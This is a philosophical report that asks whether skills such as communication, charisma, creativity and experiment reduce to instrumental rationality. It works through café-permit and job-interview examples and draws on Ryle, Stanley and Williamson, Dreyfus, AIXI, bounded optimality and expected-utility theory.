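# Can communication, charisma, creativity and experiment be reduced to instrumental rationality?

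## What the question asks

Instrumental rationality is the ability to choose effective means to one's goals. Philosophers usually treat it as one part of practical reason, which *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes as the general human capacity to decide what to do by reflecting on it. Many theories of artificial intelligence define intelligence as instrumental rationality, or something close to it. Yet people solve many practical problems by talking, winning others over, having ideas and trying things out, and little of this looks like working out means to ends. The question is whether these skills are forms of instrumental rationality or whether the definition leaves out part of what makes people good at getting things done.

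### A permit and a formula

A café owner wants to put tables on the pavement and needs a permit from a reluctant official. The permit is worth 10 units to her on the scale she uses to compare outcomes. She has time for one attempt before the season starts. She counts sending a letter as no loss and visiting the office as a loss of 1 unit. The letter would work with probability 0.2 and the visit with probability 0.35.

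Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, tells her to compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by its probability and summed:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and U(o) is what the outcome is worth to her. For the letter this gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. For the visit it gives 0.35 × 9 + 0.65 × (−1) = 2.5, which is higher, so she should go.

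The calculation is correct, and it takes the 0.35 as given because decision theory starts from such probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes decision theory as an account of which means to take given one's beliefs about how likely each is to achieve the end. But the 0.35 depends on how well the visitor talks. The visit is better than the letter only if its chance of success is above 0.3, so an awkward owner with a chance of 0.25 and an expected utility of 1.5 should write the letter, while a gifted talker with a chance of 0.6 and an expected utility of 5 should visit. Owners can use the formula to decide whether to visit, but it doesn't help them work out what to say when they get there. One can apply it again to the conversation, treating each possible opening remark as an act, but somebody still has to think of the remarks and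 estimate each one's chance of success.

Philosophers read "instrumental rationality" in two ways. The first is as a rule of coherence, which requires anyone who intends an end to intend the means they believe necessary to it. The owner would break this rule if she believed that only a visit could get her the permit, and still intended to get it while refusing to intend a visit. She does not break it by declining to visit while she thinks a letter might work. The second is as a measure of how well her choices serve her goals. An owner who goes to the wrong building because of a false belief is coherent but fails to get the permit. Even at the right building, success also takes know-how, the ability to do something well as distinct from knowing facts about how it is done.

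A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation, such as "visit on quiet weekdays, write before holidays." General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. An owner whose talents work only on this one official has little general intelligence, however many permits she collects. *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?*, a post on a rationality forum, compares a similar definition of general intelligence with a definition of instrumental rationality and remarks that the two seem to be fundamentally the same concept.

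Communication is making oneself understood and understanding others. Charisma is the power to win liking, trust or a following by one's manner and presence, beyond the content of what one says. Creativity is having new ideas that serve some purpose. For example, a shop owner who persuades the neighbouring shops to apply jointly has added a third option to the two she had. Experiment is acting in order to learn, as when she first telephones the office to ask what happened to other applications.

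### How intelligence came to mean instrumental reasoning

The usual starting point is the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason discovers relations between ideas and connections between causes and effects, and that no such discovery moves anyone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts only to learn what sum will pay his debts. The merchant is motivated by his wish to pay, and the arithmetic only guides how he acts on it. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, a passion can be criticized only when it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose "means insufficient for the designed end" because we have misjudged causes and effects. Even then, Hume adds, the judgment is unreasonable,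 not the passion.

If only judgments can be unreasonable, as Hume says, a bad choice of means is never unreasonable in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to doubt that Hume held the "Humean" view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality. Many interpreters take him to be a sceptic about practical reason altogether. Later writers kept his view that reason finds the means and something else supplies the ends, but dropped the scepticism.

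Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organizations, restated the division in the twentieth century. In a passage from *Reason in Human Affairs* that Smus copies into his reading notes, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, Simon calls reason "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can help us get somewhere but cannot tell us where to go. By Smus's summary, Simon held that the expected-utility model requires a well-defined utility function, a well-defined set of alternatives and a consistent assignment of probabilities to future events before anything can be maximized. In the permit case, somebody had to supply the 10, the letter and the visit, and the two probabilities before the formula could be applied. Spender (2024) opens *Simon and Knight* with a passage that makes the same point about reason in general, which can operate only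 after it has been given values to achieve and facts about the world.

Simon thought this "Olympian" model unsuited to human minds. His alternative, bounded rationality, starts from the limits of our computing power. It requires a mechanism to focus attention, another to generate alternatives, and an ability to acquire facts and draw inferences from them. Generating alternatives is close to creativity, and acquiring facts is close to experiment. So a writer can hold that reason is wholly instrumental without holding that it consists of calculating with numbers already known.

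Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea through the notion of a rational agent. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) tie rationality to expected success given what the agent has perceived. *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter in a later edition, gives a fuller definition. An agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A performance measure scores the sequence of environment states. For every possible history of perceptions, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximize the measure, given the evidence of that history and whatever knowledge its designer built in. Because the standard is expected rather than actual performance, a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a door that has fallen off a passing airliner was not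 irrational to cross. A man who crosses a busy road without looking is irrational, the chapter explains, because looking first raises expected performance. The definition therefore allows for experiment, which the chapter calls information gathering.

Russell and Subramanian challenged this foundation in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), published the same year as the textbook's first edition. They wrote that artificial intelligence had rested since its inception on perfect rationality, which makes demands no system can meet. They proposed bounded optimality instead. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its hardware can run would do better in its environment. This changes what we can ask of an agent, but we still judge the agent by its success on a given measure.

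Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applies the same identification to very advanced machines. By intelligence he means "something like instrumental rationality", or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He avoids the word "rationality" on its own because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. His example is Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about his future pains in the normal way except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still plan flawlessly. He argues that the narrower notion is the one relevant to what a system will do, and uses it to state the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could have almost any final goal (a goal it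 pursues for its own sake) however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

*General purpose intelligence*, a paper in defence of that thesis, goes further and treats "intelligence" as a synonym for efficiency or instrumental rationality. An agent is intelligent if it can achieve its goals in general situations, regardless of its internal workings. The paper describes a human-level AI as one that does every task at least as well as an average person, including gossiping about celebrities, composing ironic limericks and debating the role of religion in politics. Its superhuman AI writes the most successful novels and motivates employees better than anyone else. The definition therefore places conversation, wit and leadership under instrumental rationality without addressing how an agent acquires them.

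*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, makes a similar complaint. It finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The complaint has merit, because no definition can guarantee that something skilled at means-ends reasoning can also do everything people do, including charming officials.

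This question is separate from an older philosophical dispute about whether being rational in one's actions is just being instrumentally rational. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, reports the suggestion that it is, which would mean that it is not always rational to be moral. That dispute is about whether a café owner who could safely bribe the official has any reason not to. Settling it would not tell us whether her skill at talking is a form of means-ends reasoning.

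### Four senses of "reduce"

The claim that a skill reduces to instrumental rationality can mean at least four things. The writers above do not divide the claim this way, and the labels below are this report's own.

- *Reduction as standard*: the skill is good exactly so far as it helps reach the agent's goals.
- *Reduction as description*: an observer can describe the skilled behaviour as maximizing expected utility.
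- *Reduction as mechanism*: the skill works by reasoning from goals to means.
- *Reduction as production*: optimizing a system for success at its goals is enough to give it the skill.

Suppose the café owner makes her visit, notices a photograph of a sailing boat on the desk and asks about it because she likes boats. She and the official talk for twenty minutes, and he signs the permit. Given suitable probabilities, an observer could describe each of her remarks as the best available means to the permit. But she has no such calculation in mind, and by the second minute she has forgotten the permit. The claim about description therefore holds here, while the claim about mechanism seems to fail. *Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the agent function, which is the complete table of what an agent does after each history of perceptions, from the agent program, which runs inside the agent and produces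 those actions. Quite different programs can produce the same table. A defender of mechanism may reply that the owner was reasoning unconsciously. She may have been, but the table alone does not support that claim about her brain.

The opposite case is a plodding applicant who asks himself before every step what would bring the permit nearer. He always reasons from goals to means, but he does it badly. On Monday he chooses the visit, and on Tuesday he chooses the letter, though none of the figures have changed. Mechanism holds for whatever skill he has, but nobody can describe his choices as maximizing expected utility with the 10, the 1 and the two probabilities held fixed. Letting the utilities differ between the two days might save the description. How often that fix is available, and what it is worth, is a separate dispute.

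A third applicant gets her permit by inventing a sick child. She planned the lie as a means, and the figures fit her choice, so reduction as mechanism and reduction as description both hold. If she gave up nothing she cared about by lying, then by reduction as standard she also communicated well. Many people would say she communicated badly, since the official now believes something false, and for them this reduction fails. A defender of the reduction will answer that they are making a moral objection to how she used her skill, not to the skill itself.

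To test production, we need a different kind of case. Suppose a programmer puts a program through a hundred thousand simulated interviews, and after each one adjusts it so that whatever won the permit becomes more likely next time. If the program ends up talking as well as the woman who liked boats, production holds for this skill, whether or not anything inside the program resembles reasoning. If it falls short, because the simulated officials fall for flattery that real ones see through, or because it never finds a good opening, production fails, at least for this training. We could still judge its talk by the permits it wins, so reduction as standard would survive.

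Existing definitions of intelligence differ in which of these claims they bear on. Bostrom's phrase about prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning names processes, so it leans toward mechanism. *General purpose intelligence* considers only whether the agent reaches its goals, not its inner processes. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, also reads his definition as being about reaching goals. It infers that an agent might not need true beliefs to get what it wants, just as natural selection could favour false beliefs that aid survival. For example, an applicant might wrongly believe that every official likes her, and get her permits because this belief makes her smile when she walks in.

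## Being rational and being skilled

The coherence reading and the success reading of instrumental rationality disagree about someone who picks the right means but carries it out badly. For example, a shy man at a job interview knows that a warm, relaxed answer to the opening question would win the panel over. He intends to give one and he tries, but his voice goes flat, he looks down at the table, and the panel appoints somebody else.

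### Coherent and unskilled

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the coherence rule to cases where a person believes he will achieve his end only if he intends the means, and intends it now. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows it will hurt need not intend to cause pain, because she can expect to pull the tooth without that intention, but she must intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork. The candidate satisfies the rule without these exceptions, because he wanted the job, thought a warm answer was the only way to get it, and intended to give one.

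Suppose a second candidate has exactly the same intentions and beliefs as the first, but also has an easy manner. The two men are equally coherent, but only the second is good at interviews, so coherence cannot be what makes him good at them. Someone can also be skilled without being coherent, like a charmer who believes he must prepare, never forms the intention to do so, and still wins over the panel.

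A defender of the coherence reading might answer that the shy man's intentions were too coarse, and that he should also have intended to look up, slow down and smile. That might help a little, but he can intend each of these things and still do it woodenly, and then the defender has to break "look up" into smaller means. Eventually the list reaches things he just does, well or badly, and coherence requires nothing more of him.

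On the success reading, whether the shy candidate chose rationally depends on how finely we describe his options. If they were "give a warm answer" and "give a dull one", he chose correctly but failed to carry out his choice. If they were all the sequences of sound and movement that his throat and face can produce, a warm answer was among them and he produced a different one. Under the finer description, lacking a skill is failing to select the best act, and an agent that always selected the best act would be charming whenever charm served its goals. This makes skill part of rationality by definition, but it does not explain what the charming candidate has that the shy one lacks.

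Success is also a poor guide to know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells a case by the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Susie smokes to annoy Joe, and whenever she smokes she taps the packet without noticing. Joe doesn't mind smoke but hates the tapping, so Susie always succeeds, yet she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him. Boylan's *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* describes a case that philosophers have used to argue that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. Rachmaninov breaks a finger and can no longer play some runs in his Third Piano Concerto, though he remembers perfectly how he used to play them. Some philosophers say he still knows how to play them, and others say he has kept at most part of that knowledge.

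### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering relevant truths and then acting on them. He called supporters of this idea intellectualists. An intellectualist would say that a good candidate does well in an interview because he first considers truths about how to sound warm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version of Ryle's argument with three premises:

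- *Action*: whoever performs an act uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- *Intellectualism*: knowing how to perform an act consists in knowing some proposition.
- *Contemplation*: to use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose the candidate answers a question. He uses his knowledge of how to answer (Action). This is knowledge of a proposition, perhaps that one should open with a story (Intellectualism), and to use it he has to contemplate that proposition (Contemplation). But contemplating is also an act, so he needs to know how to do that, which means knowing and contemplating a further proposition, and so on without end. He would never speak. Since people do answer questions, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected Intellectualism.

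Ryle himself framed the argument in terms of intelligence. People can think stupidly as well as act stupidly, so if an act got its intelligence only from earlier thinking, that thinking would have to get its intelligence from something earlier still. He compared this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

Ryle also argued that someone can know truths without knowing how to apply them. A clever chess player might teach a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent could memorize them all and still play badly, because the right maxim doesn't occur to him in time or he can't see how it fits the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would itself have to be applied. Ryle borrowed another case from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil accepts the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds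 a new premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts that too and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference.

Ryle considered a reply that comes very close to instrumental rationality, which is that know-how might be knowledge that certain kinds of action, in certain situations, tend to have certain results. The café owner needed to know this before she could put a probability on her visit. Ryle answered that someone could accept any number of such generalizations and still not know how to cook, while a clever cook might never have considered one. He added that people can be good or bad at drawing sound generalizations from experience. This skill cannot depend on already having a generalization about how to generalize, or nobody could have started. An intellectualist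 can say that the cook believes the generalizations without ever having considered them, but this does not explain how she came to believe the right ones, so the point about induction is harder to answer.

### Know-how as knowledge of facts

For half a century most philosophers thought Ryle was right. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. Their reply to the regress argument followed an earlier book by Carl Ginet. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. So Action is plausible only for intentional acts, and contemplating a proposition often isn't one. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate it. Ginet also rejected Contemplation outright. People leaving a room turn the knob and push,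 acting on their knowledge that this opens the door, and they need not put that knowledge into words, even silently.

These replies defeat the three-premise version. They apply less clearly to Ryle himself, because he was attacking inner acts of thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, anyone who describes the dispute in terms of mental states of grasping propositions has already begged the question against him.

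Brian Weatherson gives a newer version of the regress that does not need intentional acts. Remembering to check the blind spot while reversing a car can be intelligent without being intentional, and so can using the right piece of knowledge at the right moment. If using knowledge well takes know-how, and know-how is more knowledge of facts, then the driver must also use this further knowledge well, which takes still more know-how, and so on. Intellectualists can respond that using knowledge well is only evidence of know-how, as rings are evidence of a tree's age, and that know-how need not guide that use. This is hard to accept in the case of Ryle's chess players, who know the same maxims and differ precisely in whether they use the right one.

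*The Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarizes Stanley and Williamson's positive account through their example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". They argued partly from the grammatical likeness between "knows how to ride" and "knows where to find an Italian newspaper", since someone who knows where to find one knows a fact that answers a question. But Russian speakers ascribe know-how with a verb, *umetj*, that never takes a question or a that-clause, so English grammar is weak evidence about the mind.

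Critics have focused on the phrase "practical mode of presentation". Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her but still can't swim. He knows this fact, so on Stanley and Williamson's account he must know it under the wrong mode. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the problem, and John Koethe has suspected that they reintroduce know-how under another name.

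Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations the system can execute and combines them. Someone who represents swimming this way has instructions she can carry out, and so can swim. This makes the notion clearer, but the account works because the smallest operations are things the swimmer can already do, which Ryle could accept.

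A patient known as HM lost the ability to form new memories of facts after surgery for epilepsy. Over ten trials, he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved without retaining any new facts, which seems to favour Ryle. However, HM could not begin any trial until somebody told him again what the task was, so his performance also required some knowledge of facts.

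Intellectualism matters to the reduction because the fact that a skilled person knows is about means. According to one argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who does something intentionally must know of some means that it is a way for them to do it, and know-how is at least partly this knowledge. For example, people don't intentionally win fair lotteries because they know of no means to win. Kieran Setiya objects that a man who doesn't know his paralysis has healed may intentionally clench his fist without believing he can. Even if the argument survives this objection, it reduces know-how to knowledge of means. It doesn't support the claim that skilled people reason from goals to means, since intellectualists themselves stress that we use such knowledge automatically.

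*Skill* (Stanley and Williamson 2017) defines a skill as a disposition to form the knowledge one needs to guide an action at the time, and conversation is one of its examples. A good talker comes to know that she should speak now, and a minute later that she should stop. Strength and speed are not part of skill on this definition, so a very strong man can win a boxing match without being good at boxing. The shy candidate knew in advance that warmth would work, but he may have lacked the disposition to recognize, moment by moment, what would be warm to say.

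### Skill that nobody can state

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, drawing on both laboratory work and everyday skills. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave a rule for balancing on a bicycle. A rider who begins to fall steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean the curvature of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Very few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner, who could not do the calculation in time and must also watch the traffic.

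Stanley has answered arguments of this sort with the example of a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe his technique but can act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The example is a fair reply to anyone who infers that the boxer knows no facts about his method, but it doesn't support the view that he works out his punches from stated rules.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the difference between skill and rule-following to argue against artificial intelligence. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at set speeds because the instructor told him to, while an expert responds to the whole situation and no longer applies the rule. The leading AI programs of the time consisted of facts and rules that programmers had written down. Dreyfus argued that if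 expertise doesn't consist of rules, adding more of them would never produce it. He also argued that a program would need some way to tell which of its facts were relevant, a difficulty related to the frame problem.

Stanley and Williamson take up Dreyfus's objection about novelty, that an expert surgeon can adjust her scalpel to a surprising complication when a novice who has read the same journals cannot. They reply that the surgeon's skill gives her new knowledge on the spot. Likewise, advanced cricketers facing a ball at up to 160 kilometres an hour pick up information from the bowler's arm before he lets go. This reply deals with novelty but leaves open where the surgeon and the batsman got their dispositions to gain such knowledge.

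Neural networks acquire skill through training. Engineers adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs improve, rather than writing down rules for the task. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, began with the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. When its network chose moves without lookahead, it reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, which scores players by their results. An earlier program that had beaten the European champion was rated 3,144. So a computer can play expert Go without reasoning ahead and without anyone stating the maxims of good play. The hardware still follows rules for arithmetic, but those rules contain no advice about Go.

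This result supports Dreyfus's description of expertise but undermines the conclusion he drew from it about the limits of computers. But intuition can be overrated. Explicit calculation added a great deal to the same network, which rated 5,185 when it could search ahead. By 1992 Dreyfus had accepted that his objection to rules did not apply to networks. He argued instead that a network would generalize to new cases as people do only if it shared something like our bodies and needs. Go hardly tests this claim because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Language models do test it, and their fluency in open conversation without a human body is evidence against its strongest version.

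### Judging the program

A decision theorist can concede most of Ryle's point. Expected utility can be used to evaluate an agent's whole way of responding to situations, without describing what the agent thinks before it acts. Russell and Subramanian take this approach, defining an agent by what it does and leaving open whether it thinks at all. On this view, a quick, charming reply made without thought can be fully rational if the best program for the situation would have produced it.

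If we ignore limits on computing power, we can specify what the best program would do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) surveys work on such an agent, called AIXI. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward. If it knew the probabilities governing its environment, it could find the best action by standard methods, working backwards from the last step. It does not know them, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

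The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, known as Solomonoff induction. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), and programs that contradict the observations get weight zero. Suppose the data so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, and there are only two programs. A 5-bit program alternates forever, and an 8-bit program alternates for four symbols and then prints only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If the next symbol is 1, only the 8-bit program remains.

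AIXI combines these predictions with maximization. At step *k*, with *m* as the last step, it chooses

a(k) = argmax over a(k) Σ over e(k) … max over a(m) Σ over e(m) [r(k) + … + r(m)] × Σ over q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a(i) is an action, e(i) is the observation and reward that follow it, and r(i) is the reward alone. The final sum is over every program *q* that would output e(1) to e(m) in response to actions a(1) to a(m). Read from right to left, the formula weights each possible future by the programs that predict it, multiplies that weight by the future's total reward, and then alternates between averaging over what might happen and picking the best action.

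An AIXI agent at the interview would consider every program that could be generating the panel's behaviour and say whatever it expected to bring the most reward. It has no component for charm, but Hutter thinks most traits of intelligence are implicit in doing well across many environments. If he is right, AIXI would be charming whenever that increased its reward.

Nobody can run AIXI. Finding the weights requires knowing which programs produce a given history, but some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. Capping the length and running time of the programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but even at 100 bits, which is very short for a program, there are about 10^30 strings to check. Researchers have built rough approximations that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified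 poker by trial and error, without being given the rules, but these games are far simpler than a job interview.

An actual agent needs a standard it could meet. Russell and Subramanian point out that it is not enough to reach the right answer eventually, since a chess program might choose the right move and take 10^50 times too long to do so. Their bounded optimality asks for the best program that a given machine can run:

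l* = argmax over l ∈ L(M) of V(l, M, E)

*M* is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, *E* is the environment, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in *E*. The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for time spent thinking. While a program computes, the agent does nothing and the environment keeps changing, so V already reflects the delay.

Bounded optimality still isn't the same thing as skill. The shy man would be bounded optimal if every program his brain could run that did better with interview panels did worse elsewhere, but he still wouldn't get the job. If practice could make him better at interviews without making him worse at other things, he is not yet bounded optimal.

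In psychology, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) made a similar proposal in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. They look for the mental strategy *h*, among those that a brain can carry out, with the greatest expected utility after subtracting the cost of time and effort:

h* = argmax over h of E[u(result of h)] − E[cost(h)]

A researcher states the problem people face, lists the strategies they might use and the time and effort each takes, derives the best one, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, she revises her assumptions. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting number tend to stop before they reach the correct value. Stopping early can still be the best strategy if each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before. The method can explain a lot, but it is a weak test if the researcher can keep revising her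 assumptions about time and effort until the behaviour comes out as optimal.

### When thinking costs time

Suppose a member of the panel makes a friendly joke, and a good response is worth 10 units to the candidate. If the candidate answers at once, from habit, the response is good with probability 0.7. Thinking first raises that probability. In the room, each second of silence lowers his payoff by 1 unit because the panel starts to find him awkward. On a slow video link, each second lowers it by only 0.3 units because the panel blames the connection for most of the pause.

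| Seconds of thought | Chance of a good response | Value in the room | Value on the slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 7.5 |

In the room he should not think at all, even though thinking would give him a better response. On the slow link he should think for three seconds.

He could first work out how long to think, but that calculation would take time too. If it takes two seconds and doesn't improve the joke he makes in return, his value in the room falls from 7 to 5. Deciding whether the calculation is worth making would also take time. The statistician I. J. Good defined a type of rationality as maximizing expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation, but Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than solving the original problem. This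 resembles Ryle's regress, except that each extra layer of thought here takes time, whereas each of Ryle's needed intelligence of its own.

Comparing whole programs avoids the problem. Suppose half the candidate's interviews are in the room and half are on the slow link. On average, always answering at once is worth 7, always thinking for three seconds is worth 6.55, and calculating afresh every time is worth 6. The rule "answer at once in the room, wait three seconds on the link" is worth 7.3, because he can tell which kind of interview he is in without taking any time. He has to have the rule, but he doesn't have to justify it to himself during the interview.

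The candidate's quick answer may be more than a habit. Ryle distinguished drill, which teaches a circus seal to perform tricks blindly, from training, which teaches a recruit to read a map and notice when he has misread it. If the candidate would notice when a remark fell flat and recover, his quick answer is a skill in Ryle's sense, and the program that contains it is more complicated than the table suggests.

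### Finding the program

The formula for bounded optimality defines the best program as the one that scores highest, but it gives no method for finding that program. Trying them all is hopeless, since there are more than 10^300 strings of 1,000 bits, and measuring V for even one of them requires knowing how panels would react to it. Russell and Subramanian constructed programs that they could prove optimal, and illustrated the method with an automated mail-sorting facility. But they did this for a simple class of machines, where the designer could take the decision procedures, their speed and their quality as given and only had to arrange them well. They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would make up its shortfall. That standard is easier to meet, but the designer still needs good procedures to start from, and the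 candidate in the interview lacks them.

One could make the search for a better program part of the candidate's own program. But the search takes time and can be done well or badly, so we would then have to explain how he came to search well instead of how he came to speak well. Alternatively, the search could happen before the interview, through evolution, his upbringing, or a year of practice. In that case, the earlier process explains his skill, and we can use the formula only to check the result. A voice coach who knew only the formula could rank the candidate's rehearsals by how well a panel received them, but would have no idea what to ask him to try next.

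## Whether skilled behaviour is always utility maximisation

To test reduction as description, an observer notes what the café owner chooses and what she would choose if the options were different, then looks for utilities that make each choice the best available. If the observer can always find them, the reduction holds.

### The representation theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when such utilities exist. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B if she strictly prefers A. The lottery pA + (1−p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists the four axioms:

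- *Completeness*: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, neither of them 0 or 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p between 0 and 1.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that she likes A at least as much as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

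Suppose the café owner could get a permit for six tables, a permit for one bench, or a refusal, and that she prefers them in that order. Set u(tables) = 1 and u(refusal) = 0. We offer her a choice between the bench for certain and a gamble between the tables and a refusal, and raise the chance of the tables until she is indifferent. If that point is 0.6, then u(bench) = 0.6. A coin toss between the tables and the bench then has an expected utility of 0.8, so the axioms require her to prefer it to a 0.75 chance of the tables with a refusal otherwise.

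The 0.6 summarizes her preferences but doesn't explain them. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but the theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, twenty numbers are enough to work out every choice among them.

### Why capable agents might obey the axioms

The theorem doesn't show that anybody satisfies the axioms. The usual argument that capable agents will satisfy them relies on a trick called a money pump. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a much-cited informal version of this argument. In one of Bales's examples, an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. She starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another penny to swap that for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. She is now three pence poorer with nothing to show for it, and a trader can repeat the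 cycle.

Bales breaks the argument into three premises and rejects all of them. The first is that a trader could lead anyone who violates an axiom into a guaranteed loss like this one. The second is that advanced AI systems will not be open to such losses. By the theorem, these systems would then behave as if they maximized expected utility. The third premise is that knowing this would help us predict what they do, which is why the conclusion matters in practice.

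The first fails for continuity. Imagine an owner who would never accept any risk of losing her licence, however small, for a better permit. She will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk, and the same penny to remove a risk of 0.01 per cent or one a million times smaller. She gets something she wants for her penny, even if paying it may look foolish, so the loss isn't guaranteed, and nobody has found a money pump that guarantees one. Some formal models of choice drop continuity, but they constrain behaviour less.

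The second premise is supported by the fact that people will work hard to make AI systems competent, and being easy to exploit is a kind of incompetence. Bales counters that company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, and a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every director's own preferences are transitive. Presumably few outsiders can exploit this, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. Full coherence would also require computing expected utilities over a detailed model of the world, which is intractable, and tidying up preferences takes effort that could go into, say, learning how the stock market works.

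Most real exploitation doesn't use circular preferences. A fraudster tells lies, and an employer with all the bargaining power pays badly. An agent could satisfy all four axioms and still fall for a con man's patter, because seeing through it is a skill that the axioms don't require. The second premise is therefore true only as a tendency, in that competitive pressure will push systems some way towards coherence, mostly in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to take advantage of them.

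### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The third premise faces an objection associated with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes it, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximizing some utility function does not show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense.

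The proof assigns positive utility to each action the agent takes and zero to everything else it could have done, so its behaviour maximizes utility. Even the woman with the fruit can be a maximizer if we let outcomes include times. She values a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. These preferences don't conflict, and she got three things she wanted for her three pence.

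We can also describe the plodding applicant who changed his mind overnight as maximising utility, by saying that he values visiting on Mondays and writing on Tuesdays. We could do the same for any behaviour, so we learn nothing about him from it. The shy candidate maximises utility too, under a function that ranks a flat voice and a lowered gaze above everything else he could have done in that interview. If the description fits him as well as it fits the man who got the job, it can't explain what made the successful man good.

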